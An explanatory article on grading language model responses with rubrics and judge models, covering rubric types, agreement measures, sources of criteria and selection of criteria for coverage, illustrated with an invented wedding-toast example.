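# Fine-grained rubric-based evaluation of language model responses

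## What a graded rubric is and how a judge model applies it

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and developers now score language models' responses the same way. Each criterion names one quality or requirement. A second language model, the judge model, reads the response and the criterion and returns a verdict. The method is meant for open-ended work such as essays, medical advice and research reports, because an ordinary program can check a sum but not qualities such as the kindness of a condolence letter.

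Suppose someone asks a model for a funny two-minute toast for the wedding of a colleague, Kwame, who is marrying Esi in Accra, Ghana. (The couple, the toasts and all their numbers are invented.) A task-specific rubric, one written for this prompt alone, might have five criteria. The judge model answers yes or no to whether the toast names the couple and whether it fits the time, which means at most about 280 words at an ordinary speaking pace. It scores the other three criteria, cultural awareness, humour and warmth, from 1 to 5. Here are the verdicts on two toasts.

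| Criterion | Toast A | Toast B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the couple | yes | yes |
| Fits the time | no | yes |
| Cultural awareness | 3 | 5 |
| Humour | 4 | 1 |
| Warmth | 5 | 2 |
| Average, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the average, a yes counts as 1, a no counts as 0, and the five levels are spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Both toasts average 0.65. Toast A is too long, while Toast B is short and suits the guests but isn't funny at all, which is a serious fault because the request was for a funny toast. Someone who saw only the averages would think the toasts were equally good and wouldn't know what to fix in either.

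Separate verdicts can also help improve the instruction given to a model. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a small model reviewed ten scientific papers, and a judge model scored the reviews on ten yes/no criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. Another model then rewrote the instruction based on the failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85. A different judge model, grading fresh reviews, found a smaller rise, from 0.58 to 0.74. The paper compared the rewritten instruction with the vague one and an expert's, but not with one rewritten from an overall score alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the separate verdicts.

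### Three forms of rubric

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A holistic rubric asks for a single overall judgment, such as how good a toast is from 1 to 5. An analytic rubric has several graded criteria, each scored separately. An atomic rubric breaks the task into yes/no criteria. Education researchers would call this last form a checklist and reserve "rubric" for criteria with described levels, but people who evaluate language models call both rubrics.

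The toast rubric uses a yes/no criterion for whether Esi's name appears and a graded one for humour. A yes/no criterion for humour would give the same verdict to a toast that raises one smile and a toast that has the whole room laughing. Rao and Callison-Burch noticed that existing benchmarks mostly use one type of scale, and built CHARM-100, a test set whose six criteria mix types. One of the six uses unordered categories, which suit questions such as what kind of error an answer contains.

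Splitting a rubric into more criteria doesn't always improve grading. Zhang (2026), whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that on tasks demanding completeness, a judge with a detailed rubric did better when it gave one overall verdict than when it checked the items one at a time. The likely reason is that checking individual items can miss a large omission that none of them covers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also cites several studies in which judge models matched human raters more closely on a single overall judgment than on several distinct ones. Each extra criterion gives the judge another chance to be wrong, and a specific quality may well be harder to judge than overall quality.

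### From essay marking to judge models

Suskie (2023) traces the rubric to Paul Diederich of the Educational Testing Service. In 1961, Diederich and two colleagues tried to find out what readers responded to in student papers. They studied the comments of readers who had sorted papers by their own preferences alone. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated observations, they found five dimensions. One was ideas, which included relevance, clarity, quantity, development and persuasiveness. Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, dates Diederich's analytical scale for student essays to 1966. In studies of university teaching published between 2005 and 2017, most rubrics scored each criterion separately, typically on four or five described levels.

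Judge models came into wide use in 2023. Chen and colleagues cite MT-Bench, a benchmark from that year, as an example of overall judging, and G-Eval, also from 2023, as an early example of scoring by separate dimensions. FLASK, which scores an answer skill by skill, and Prometheus, a family of open models specialised in judging, developed scoring by dimension further. In 2024 the TICK method turned each user's instruction into its own yes/no checklist, and in 2025 HealthBench applied yes/no criteria written by physicians to medical conversations. Developers have since begun to use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that score well. The judge's errors then affect what the model learns as well as how models are ranked.

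Chen and colleagues divide this work into five phases, from overall judgments to rubrics that models write for themselves. The phases overlap, since overall and criterion-based judging appeared in the same year and both are still in use.

### One judge call, step by step

Autorubric, the open-source software that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, gives the judge model general instructions, a yes/no criterion, a note on whether the criterion describes something desirable or undesirable, and the response. The user can also supply the original request. The instructions tell the judge to consider only this criterion and not to let the response's overall quality sway it. The judge must answer in a fixed, machine-readable format with one of three verdicts (met, unmet or cannot assess) and an explanation of one or two sentences that cites the response. "Cannot assess" is for rare cases such as garbled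 text or a missing attachment.

Some criteria describe something undesirable, such as "mocks the groom's family". As with any other criterion, the judge decides only whether the thing described is present, so "met" means that the response contains the mockery. A negative weight then applies the penalty.

For a graded criterion, the judge chooses from numbered options, each with a description, instead of answering yes or no. On humour, level 1 might read "contains no joke", level 3 "contains jokes that would do for any wedding" and level 5 "contains several jokes that depend on knowing this couple". The instructions tell the judge to read every option before choosing, not to default to the middle when unsure, and in borderline cases to choose the description that best matches specific evidence in the response. Many judge models are influenced by an option's position in the list, so Autorubric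 shuffles the options. It also gives each option a fixed value between 0 and 1, so that an option's score does not depend on its position.

For Toast A, the judge might return level 4 on humour and explain that the story about Kwame's colour-coded lunch schedule is particular to him but the closing joke is stock. Such explanations help people audit the verdicts, but they are weak evidence of how the judge reached those verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves warn that a model's explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

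Autorubric makes a separate call for every criterion and every judge, so five criteria and three judges mean fifteen calls. A single call could cover the whole rubric at lower cost, with the danger of halo, a general impression of the response leaking into its scores on separate criteria. Once the verdicts are in, the program combines them, most simply as a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

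Here $v_i$ is the value of the verdict on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, both toasts get 0.65, as above. If humour counts three times as much as each other criterion, Toast A rises to 0.68 and Toast B drops to 0.46. By default, Autorubric excludes from both sums any criterion the judge could not assess.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test whether a judge model's verdicts are trustworthy by comparing them with human verdicts on a sample of responses. Several measures of agreement are common, and the same judge can look much better on one than on another.

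For example, on the yes/no criterion for length, human raters find that 90 of 100 toasts fit the time and 10 overrun. The judge model passes 86 of the 90 that fit and wrongly passes 6 of the 10 that overrun.

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here (86 + 4)/100 = 0.90. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every toast without reading it would also reach 0.90.

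Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on each class, which here is (86/90 + 4/10)/2 = 0.68. The judge that passes everything scores 0.50.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of each class. A class's F1 score is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts the items correctly put in the class, $FP$ those wrongly put in it and $FN$ those wrongly left out. The F1 scores here are 0.95 for toasts that fit and 0.44 for toasts that overrun, so macro-F1 is 0.69. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) warns that a second formula is also called macro-F1, and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same data.

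Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. The judge passes 92 toasts and the people pass 90, so two raters passing toasts at random at those rates would agree with probability $p_e$ = 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.836. Kappa is therefore 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

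*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for using balanced accuracy when the aim is to compare how often models do something. The argument rests on a derivation. Let $x$ be the true rate of some behaviour, and let the judge flag a share $TPR$ of real cases and a share $FPR$ of the others. The judge then reports a rate of $TPR \cdot x + FPR \cdot (1-x)$, so a true difference $\Delta x$ between two models is reported as $(TPR - FPR)\,\Delta x$. The factor in brackets is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$. The judge of toast lengths flags 40% of the overruns and 4% of the rest, so if one model overran 20 percentage points more often than another, the judge would report a gap of about 7 points.

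The best-scoring judge can depend on the measure used. In one case from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scored higher on exact agreement (0.90 to 0.85), but A scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). They also simulated choosing among three judges at a time. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the models 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for exact agreement.

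They also object that kappa measures consistency between two labellers, when what matters is accuracy against the truth. This is persuasive for length, which can be checked with a word count, but much less so for humour, where the judge can only be checked against other people's opinions. A more practical problem is that kappa can fall when nearly all verdicts are the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a data set with exact agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of only 0.59. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports exact agreement alongside the corrected figures because a low kappa may reflect lopsided data rather than an erratic judge.

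When criteria are graded, measuring agreement between raters also requires deciding how much a near miss should count. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a miss of one level counts as 1 and a miss of three levels counts as 9. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to scores from 1 to 5, taking the distances between levels into account. Rank correlation, most often Spearman's, measures only how similarly two raters order the responses.

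Four toasts are enough to show how these measures differ. Human raters put them at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 for humour. A generous judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. An erratic judge gives the first three 1, 2 and 3, but gives the funniest toast a 1.

| Measure | Generous judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.10 |
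| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The generous judge would work well for choosing the best toast but badly for enforcing a pass mark of 4. Real judge models show a similar pattern. On the four graded criteria of CHARM-100, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a Gemini model chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.79. A language model generated the reference labels, so these figures are better evidence of how much the measures differ than of how closely the judge agrees with people.

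A judge's kappa can be called good or bad only by comparison with the kappas between humans, because people disagree with one another too. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges' kappas with the ten pairwise kappas among five human annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses this kind of comparison as a test, which a judge passes if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average. The models that passed had kappas between 0.78 and 0.82.

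Judge and human verdicts also have to be compared on each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judge models on seven yes/no criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Similarly, a judge of wedding toasts could agree well with humans overall by checking names and counting words correctly, even if its verdicts on humour were little better than chance.

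## Where evaluation criteria come from

A judge model could agree with people on every criterion in a rubric and still rate wedding toasts badly if the rubric left out humour. Some developers use one list of criteria for every prompt. Others build collections of thousands of criteria, keep a separate list for each type of task, or write a new rubric for each prompt. Language models now write many of the criteria.

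### One list for every prompt

*Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes FLASK, a 2023 method that scores responses skill by skill, as using a fixed list of 12 skills. Many evaluations use shorter lists of broad qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A fixed list takes little work because people write it only once, and it makes scores on different tasks easier to compare.

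Suppose a judge scores the two toasts for Kwame and Esi on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, each from 1 to 5. Toast B, the short one without a joke, might get 4, 5 and 5. Toast A is funnier and warmer, but it might get 4, 5 and 4 because it is too long and rambles. Toast B wins, even though the user asked for a funny toast.

None of the three criteria covers humour, warmth, length or the guests in Accra. A judge could lower the helpfulness score for the missing jokes, but the criterion doesn't require it. Accuracy makes up a third of the score, although a toast contains few facts to check beyond the couple's names.

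### Large collections of criteria

Prometheus, a family of open judge models, lets the user supply the criterion. In the prompt printed in *Prometheus* (2023), the judge receives an instruction, a response, a reference answer that deserves a 5, and one criterion with a description of each level from 1 to 5. It writes feedback and then a score. A judge must be trained on many criteria to follow whichever one a user supplies, and *SaMer* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prometheus's training data contains over 1,000 rubrics.

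Lee and colleagues mainly followed the Prometheus process to build 15,000 rubrics for Prometheus-Vision, a judge that also accepts images. They began by writing an instruction and a rubric by hand for each of 50 images. Then they gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, a new image together with the 50 examples and asked for three new rubrics. GPT-4V also checked whether each rubric suited its image, and Lee and colleagues repeated the request until each of 5,000 images had three suitable rubrics. The criteria can be very specific. For example, one is whether a response recognises a picture as a parody and compares it sensibly with the Mona Lisa.

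The remaining steps reversed the usual order of evaluation. GPT-4V wrote two instructions to fit each rubric, then five responses to each instruction, meant to earn scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This produced 150,000 responses with feedback. They offer good practice at applying unfamiliar criteria but not at choosing criteria for a given request, because every instruction was written to fit its rubric. The 15,000 rubrics may also be less varied than their number suggests, since one model produced them all from the same 50 examples.

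### Lists for types of task

SaMer chooses criteria according to the kind of request. Feng and colleagues defined 36 scenarios, such as creative writing, code writing and seeking medical advice, and 42 dimensions of quality based on earlier studies. Three graduate students with experience in natural language processing picked the dimensions each scenario needs and defined them for that scenario. GPT-4o then compared a total of 135,402 pairs of responses, judging each pair on the relevant dimensions.

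Prometheus reads a written criterion, whereas the resulting evaluator predicts from the request which of the 42 dimensions apply. A language model, Llama 3 8B, turns the text into a list of numbers, which three small networks take as input. The first selects the dimensions, the second scores the response on each one, and the third sets the weights for summing those scores into an overall score. A question about AI in medical diagnostics and one about errors in code therefore get different criteria and weights, without anyone writing a rubric for either.

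SaMer would probably treat the toast as creative writing and score it on mostly the same dimensions as a short story. Those dimensions suit a toast better than helpfulness, accuracy and clarity do. But the two-minute limit and the guests in Accra would affect the score only if one of the 42 dimensions happened to cover them. Another limitation is that three people from one field chose the criteria for legal documents and medical advice as well as for code.

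### Rubrics for a single prompt

The most specific criteria are written for a single prompt. For HealthBench, according to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or about ten for each. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the physicians' 14-criterion rubric for a conversation in which the user is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit. The rubric includes criteria that a general list for medical advice probably would not. For example, a response earns 10 points for explaining that the staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise, and loses 10 for recommending manoeuvres that people in labour could not perform on themselves.

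Dhole tested whether this detail helps a judge, using a subset of HealthBench questions and several judge models of different sizes from the Qwen family. For each question, the judge scored a good response and a bad one. Physicians had written the good responses. To get the bad ones, Dhole had another Qwen model answer the question while following criteria that belonged to other, randomly chosen questions. Each judge then worked under four conditions:

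- no rubric, with a single overall score
- 5 general criteria (accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following)
- 37 more detailed criteria, which many questions share
- the physicians' criteria for that particular question

With a rubric, the judge decided whether the response met each criterion, yes or no, one at a time. The response's score was the sum of the points for the criteria it met, divided by the rubric's total positive points.

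The judges consistently picked the good response most often across the models when they had the question-specific criteria. They also picked it more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Coarser criteria produced many ties because the judges decided that both responses met them.

The design favours specific criteria, though. The bad responses followed instructions meant for unrelated questions, so they would tend to miss what the question's own criteria check. A response that addresses the right question but gets a dose wrong would be a harder test. The number of criteria also differed between conditions, and a longer list makes ties less likely whatever it contains. Dhole's result is good evidence that specific criteria catch off-target answers, but weaker evidence about other kinds of bad answer.

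### Can a fixed list ever be enough?

There is also a mathematical argument against fixed lists. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, treat each criterion $c_i$ as a function that assigns a number to every pair of request and response. The true quality of the response is another such function, $R$. A rubric with $n$ criteria predicts $R$ with a weighted sum plus a constant, $\sum_i \alpha_i c_i + \beta$. They prove that for any finite list of criteria there is some $R$, varying from response to response, that has zero correlation with every such sum. The best possible prediction then has the error

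$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

which is the error of guessing the average quality every time.

The proof treats each criterion, minus its average, as a vector. Subtracting the average leaves the correlations unchanged, and two of these vectors are perpendicular when their covariance is zero. The $n$ criteria span at most $n$ dimensions, while the space of all possible measures of quality has more, so some direction is perpendicular to every criterion. Any $R$ that points along it is uncorrelated with all of them.

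Four invented toasts and two criteria are enough to show this.

| Toast | Clarity | Accuracy | True quality $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The clear and unclear toasts both have an average quality of 4, as do the accurate and inaccurate ones. So any weighted sum of clarity and accuracy is uncorrelated with $R$.

The theorem covers only weighted sums, and it assumes there are enough different responses. In the example, $R$ is high exactly when the two scores are equal, so a rule that compared the scores would predict it perfectly. With only four toasts, no such $R$ would exist if we added a third criterion that wasn't a weighted sum of the first two. The second assumption is harmless in practice because the number of possible responses is enormous.

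The proof's main limitation is that $R$ is chosen after the criteria and needn't measure anything people care about. For example, $R$ could be how closely a toast's clarity matches its accuracy. The qualities people care about tend to go together (a garbled toast is rarely funny), so scores on a general list of criteria will usually correlate somewhat with real quality.

The theorem does not favour task-specific rubrics either. A rubric for one prompt is also a finite list, so the same proof yields a measure of quality, defined over the responses to that prompt, that the rubric misses entirely. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that criteria adapted to each task avoid the problem. They present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and explicitly not as a refutation of how such criteria perform in complex real settings. So no finite list is guaranteed to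 work, but experiments are needed to find out how badly a particular list does on real tasks. When Gupta and colleagues had a model write criteria for each request before scoring, performance on RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge responses, improved by a modest 2.1%.

### Criteria written by models

Few projects can afford to have a large group of experts write the criteria, so developers increasingly have models write them. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The model can break the user's request into a checklist, as in TICK. It can also compare preferred responses with rejected ones and write criteria that distinguish them, or extract criteria from documents such as academic surveys and court judgments. In mixed approaches, a model drafts a rubric and experts correct it.

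In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how good such criteria are. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing data sets where people had already marked the better response. They kept only hard pairs. In some, the request had several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. In still others, the reasoning contained errors that the final answer might hide.

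Annotators then wrote yes/no criteria for each request, usually four to six, without seeing the two responses. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on. Each judge model chose the better response with no rubric, with criteria it had written itself, and with the human criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge's choice matched the human choice, compared with 50% for guessing.

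| Judge model | No rubric | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge did better with criteria it wrote itself, but the human criteria added another 22 to 28 percentage points. The judge was the same in each row, so the difference comes from the criteria. The gap wasn't reliably smaller for stronger models. It was 28 points for GPT-5.1 and 27 for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. All seven judges are from earlier model generations, so the gap may have changed since.

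Using more compute to sample extra rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy slipped from 48.0% with 4 rubrics to 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, well above its best result with its own criteria, and 85.3% with eight human criteria.

These figures come from pairs that Zhang and colleagues chose because the worse response looked good, which is also why two judges did worse than guessing when they had no rubric. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better response is easier to spot. Part of the gap may reflect shared taste, since people both wrote the criteria and chose the better responses. This matters less if the aim is to predict what people prefer.

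### What model-written criteria leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared the human criteria with those from five rubric-generation methods. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best of them, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which seems too strong. The annotators wrote down only what they considered essential, so an unmatched criterion could be reasonable but minor. A separate comparison partly supports this reading. In it, 18% of model-written criteria got the lowest rating for how necessary they were to the request, compared with 10% of human ones.

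The omissions in model-written rubrics are more serious than the clutter. Models often fail to check whether the task can be done as stated. One user wanted Java code to convert SQL queries to the format used by MongoDB, a database system, in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this and define which cases it would handle. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and support for "all the cases". As a result, the judge rejected a response that was honest about its limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything.

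The same problem arises when a prompt leaves out necessary information. Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. People preferred the response that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3%.

The gap was widest on safety prompts, where the right response is often a refusal. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 25% of the time with its own criteria and 91% of the time with human criteria that specified when to refuse. In all these cases, the model-written criteria measured how thoroughly the response carried out the request as stated.

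Dhole also found that model-written criteria leave out details of the user's situation. For the user in labour, Qwen3-14B wrote ten sensible criteria about urgency, warning signs and transfer to a better-equipped hospital. The criteria didn't cover working with the health post's staff while waiting for transport, or handling particular complications.

When Dhole gave the model the physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar questions, the share of physicians' criteria that it missed fell from 56% to 41%. The rank correlation between the resulting scores and those from the physicians' own criteria rose from 0.426 to as much as 0.545. However, the generated criteria became more repetitive. One might reward advising a transfer while another penalised failing to advise it, so the same advice counted twice. The method also depends on having expert rubrics for similar requests, and these may not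 exist for a request such as a wedding toast in Accra.

The toast request also lacks any description of Kwame, so an anecdote about, say, his colour-coded lunch schedule is made up unless the user supplied it. A model-written rubric might well reward personal anecdotes, as the description of level 5 for humour did earlier ("several jokes that depend on knowing this couple"). A toast full of invented memories would then score higher than one that left marked gaps for real ones. Someone who has given a wedding speech would be more likely to add a criterion such as "does not invent events in the couple's life".

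### Using one model's criteria with another judge

One model can write the criteria and another can apply them. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, studied both steps with their GER-Eval framework. Five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text: casual conversation, replies to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model produced about five to eight criteria per data set, such as coherence, engagement and relevance.

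In GER-Eval, when the models saw only a description of the task, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria, depending on the model, corresponded to criteria that the data sets' human designers had used. This result looks much better than RubricBench's, but GER-Eval's criteria describe a whole type of task, while RubricBench's concern a single request. Models seem good at naming general qualities but much worse at working out what a particular user needs.

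To test consistency within a model, Siro and colleagues had each model apply its own criteria twice, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.95, with a median of about 0.7. That is fairly consistent, but it is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because a model can repeat its own mistakes.

All five models then applied the criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.3. On conversation, agreement between the models was good for Llama's criteria (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.81) and mixed for GPT-4o's (0.39 to 0.78). On biomedical summaries, alpha fell to between −0.11 and 0.18, close to chance.

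The same models also struggled with biomedical criteria that people had written. Their scores on those criteria had correlations of only −0.09 to 0.30 with human scores, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversation. The models probably lacked the knowledge to judge the summaries, whoever wrote the criteria, so the results don't show that each model writes criteria only it can understand.

GPT-4o included humour among its criteria for conversation. The other four models' humour scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.20 to 0.59, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for coherence. Lack of specialist knowledge is a less likely explanation for the weaker agreement on humour. Casual conversation may contain too few jokes for a fair test. Still, if one model writes the humour criterion for the toasts and another applies it, the scores may differ a lot from those the first model would have given.

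## Selecting and sampling criteria for coverage

A model can write hundreds of criteria for one task, far more than most people would want to check or pay a judge to apply. Someone has to choose a short list that still has good coverage, meaning that it tests most of the requirements that matter. In a benchmark with many prompts, the prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the criteria, because even an excellent criterion for humour is of little use if hardly any prompts call for a joke.

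### Building the candidate pool

In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied how to choose criteria for due diligence, the checking that lawyers do before a company makes a large deal. They took 20 tasks from Harvey LAB, a collection of realistic legal tasks with source documents and expert rubrics. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on the other four. One test task is to write a memo to a procurement committee based on eight documents, including a draft services agreement and internal emails. Its expert rubric has 73 criteria, one of which requires the executive summary to give the total contract value, $43.2 million.

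A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote criteria from the instruction and the documents without seeing the expert rubric. It worked in five ways:

- free-form search, which proposes criteria directly from the task and documents (four separate runs)
- obligation search, which goes through the contract provisions one at a time
- cross-reference search, which follows each company, person or other entity from document to document
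- fact search, which starts from each stated fact and tests whether the finished work reflects it
- refinement, which returns to existing criteria and restores missing amounts, dates and provision numbers

Suppose the text of a report mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, but a table lists six worth $1.775 million. Comparing the two can produce a criterion that requires the memo to point out the mismatch.

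After removing duplicates, Karkehabadi and colleagues had between 336 and 478 criteria per test task. They measured coverage as recall, the share of expert criteria that at least one generated criterion matches:

$$\text{Recall}(C, R^\star) = \frac{|\{r \in R^\star : \text{some } c \in C \text{ matches } r\}|}{|R^\star|}$$

Here $R^\star$ is the expert rubric and $C$ is the set of generated criteria. Two criteria match if they express the same requirement, whatever the wording. For each expert criterion, a program found the six generated criteria closest to it in meaning, and GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether any of them matched. The full pools had an average recall of 0.876.

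### The coverage-selection gap

Nobody wants a rubric with 400 criteria, so the next step was to rank them. Karkehabadi and colleagues used a recurrence score. An embedding model turns each criterion $c$ into a vector $\phi(c)$, so that criteria with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the average cosine similarity between a criterion and its five nearest neighbours in the pool, $\mathcal{N}_5(c)$:

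$$s(c) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{N}_5(c)} \cos(\phi(c), \phi(c'))$$

A criterion scores highly if the pool contains several similar ones, on the assumption that recurring requirements are important. Computing the score requires no expert rubric and no further calls to a model.

For comparison, they used the expert rubric to make a greedy selection from the same pool. Greedy selection first takes the criterion that matches the most expert criteria, then repeatedly takes the one that adds the most new matches. This shows how much a short list from the pool could cover. It isn't a usable method, since anyone who had the expert rubric could use that rubric directly. The table gives average recall on the four test tasks.

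| Criteria selected | Ranked by recurrence | Greedy, with expert rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 | 0.368 |
| 20 | 0.144 | 0.662 | 0.518 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.573 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 | 0.527 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 | 0.345 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 | 0.154 |

With 60 criteria, greedy selection covers as much as the whole pool, while the recurrence ranking covers 0.349. Karkehabadi and colleagues call this difference the coverage-selection gap. Criteria further down the ranking therefore cover most of what the top 60 miss.

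### Why greedy selection covers more

The toast for Kwame and Esi can show what goes wrong. Suppose it must (1) be funny, (2) draw its humour from Kwame's life, (3) offend nobody, (4) thank both families, (5) last at most two minutes and (6) end by inviting the guests to raise a glass. The pool has five candidates.

| Candidate | Requirements it tests |
|---|---|
| A. Tells funny stories about Kwame that offend nobody | 1, 2, 3 |
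| B. Tells funny stories about Kwame | 1, 2 |
| C. Thanks both families and offends nobody | 3, 4 |
| D. Lasts at most two minutes | 5 |
| E. Thanks both families and invites the guests to raise a glass | 4, 6 |

With two picks, greedy selection takes A, which covers three of the six requirements, and then E, which covers two more. Ranking by recurrence takes A and B, because they are nearly the same sentence and each raises the other's score. B covers no requirement that A doesn't, so this pair covers only three requirements instead of five.

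A candidate's value depends on what is already in the set. C covers two new requirements if the set is empty, one if it already contains A, and none if it contains both A and E. Coverage always has diminishing returns, because adding one candidate never increases what another would contribute. A function with this property is called submodular.

Diminishing returns also limit how badly greedy selection can do. Suppose the best possible set of $k$ criteria covers $N$ requirements. At any stage, adding all $k$ of those criteria to the greedy set would close its shortfall from $N$, so at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy pick closes at least as much, so the shortfall after $k$ picks is at most $(1-1/k)^k N$, which is less than $N/e$. Greedy selection therefore covers at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best set covers.

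Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose two candidates are chosen from three that cover requirements {1,2,4,5}, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. Greedy selection would start with the largest and finish with five requirements, while the other two candidates together cover all six. The guarantee for greedy selection also depends on knowing what each candidate covers, and ranking by recurrence has no such guarantee.

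### New search directions against more criteria

Adding obligation search raised recall by 0.10, adding cross-reference search raised it by 0.09, and adding fact search raised it by 0.06. Generating more criteria along existing directions raised recall by at most 0.015 and lowered F1, which here combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match an expert criterion.

The likely reason is that repeated runs of the same search keep finding the same prominent requirements. Asking a model ten more times what makes a good wedding toast will mostly produce more criteria about humour and warmth. Going through the guest list one person at a time is more likely to reveal that one of the grandmothers speaks little English. Similarly, a search that must check every provision of a contract will reach obscure ones that a general reading skips.

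A search can improve coverage even when few of its criteria are relevant. On one development task, only 22% of the criteria from fact search were relevant to the expert rubric, compared with 25% from free-form search. Fact search still improved coverage in the main comparison, presumably because it found relevant criteria that the other searches had missed.

Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model either prune the pool one criterion at a time or pick a representative from each cluster of similar criteria. Both methods lowered F1 by 0.098 because they removed useful but unusual criteria. Dropping the 30% of criteria with the lowest recurrence scores raised F1 by 0.066, so recurrence is somewhat useful for discarding weak candidates, though it is poor for choosing a short list.

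### How much of the gap is real

No method that lacks the answers could be expected to close the whole gap, because greedy selection uses them. Karkehabadi and colleagues also report no result for 60 criteria chosen at random, so it's unclear how much the recurrence ranking contributed to its 0.349.

The matching may also overstate how well greedy selection performs. The expert rubrics average 62 criteria, so a recall of 0.445 means that ten generated criteria matched about 28 expert ones, or nearly three each. Matched criteria are supposed to state the same requirement, so either the experts repeated themselves or the model matched too generously. Generous matching would help greedy selection most, because greedy selection picks the candidates with the most matches, including mistaken ones.

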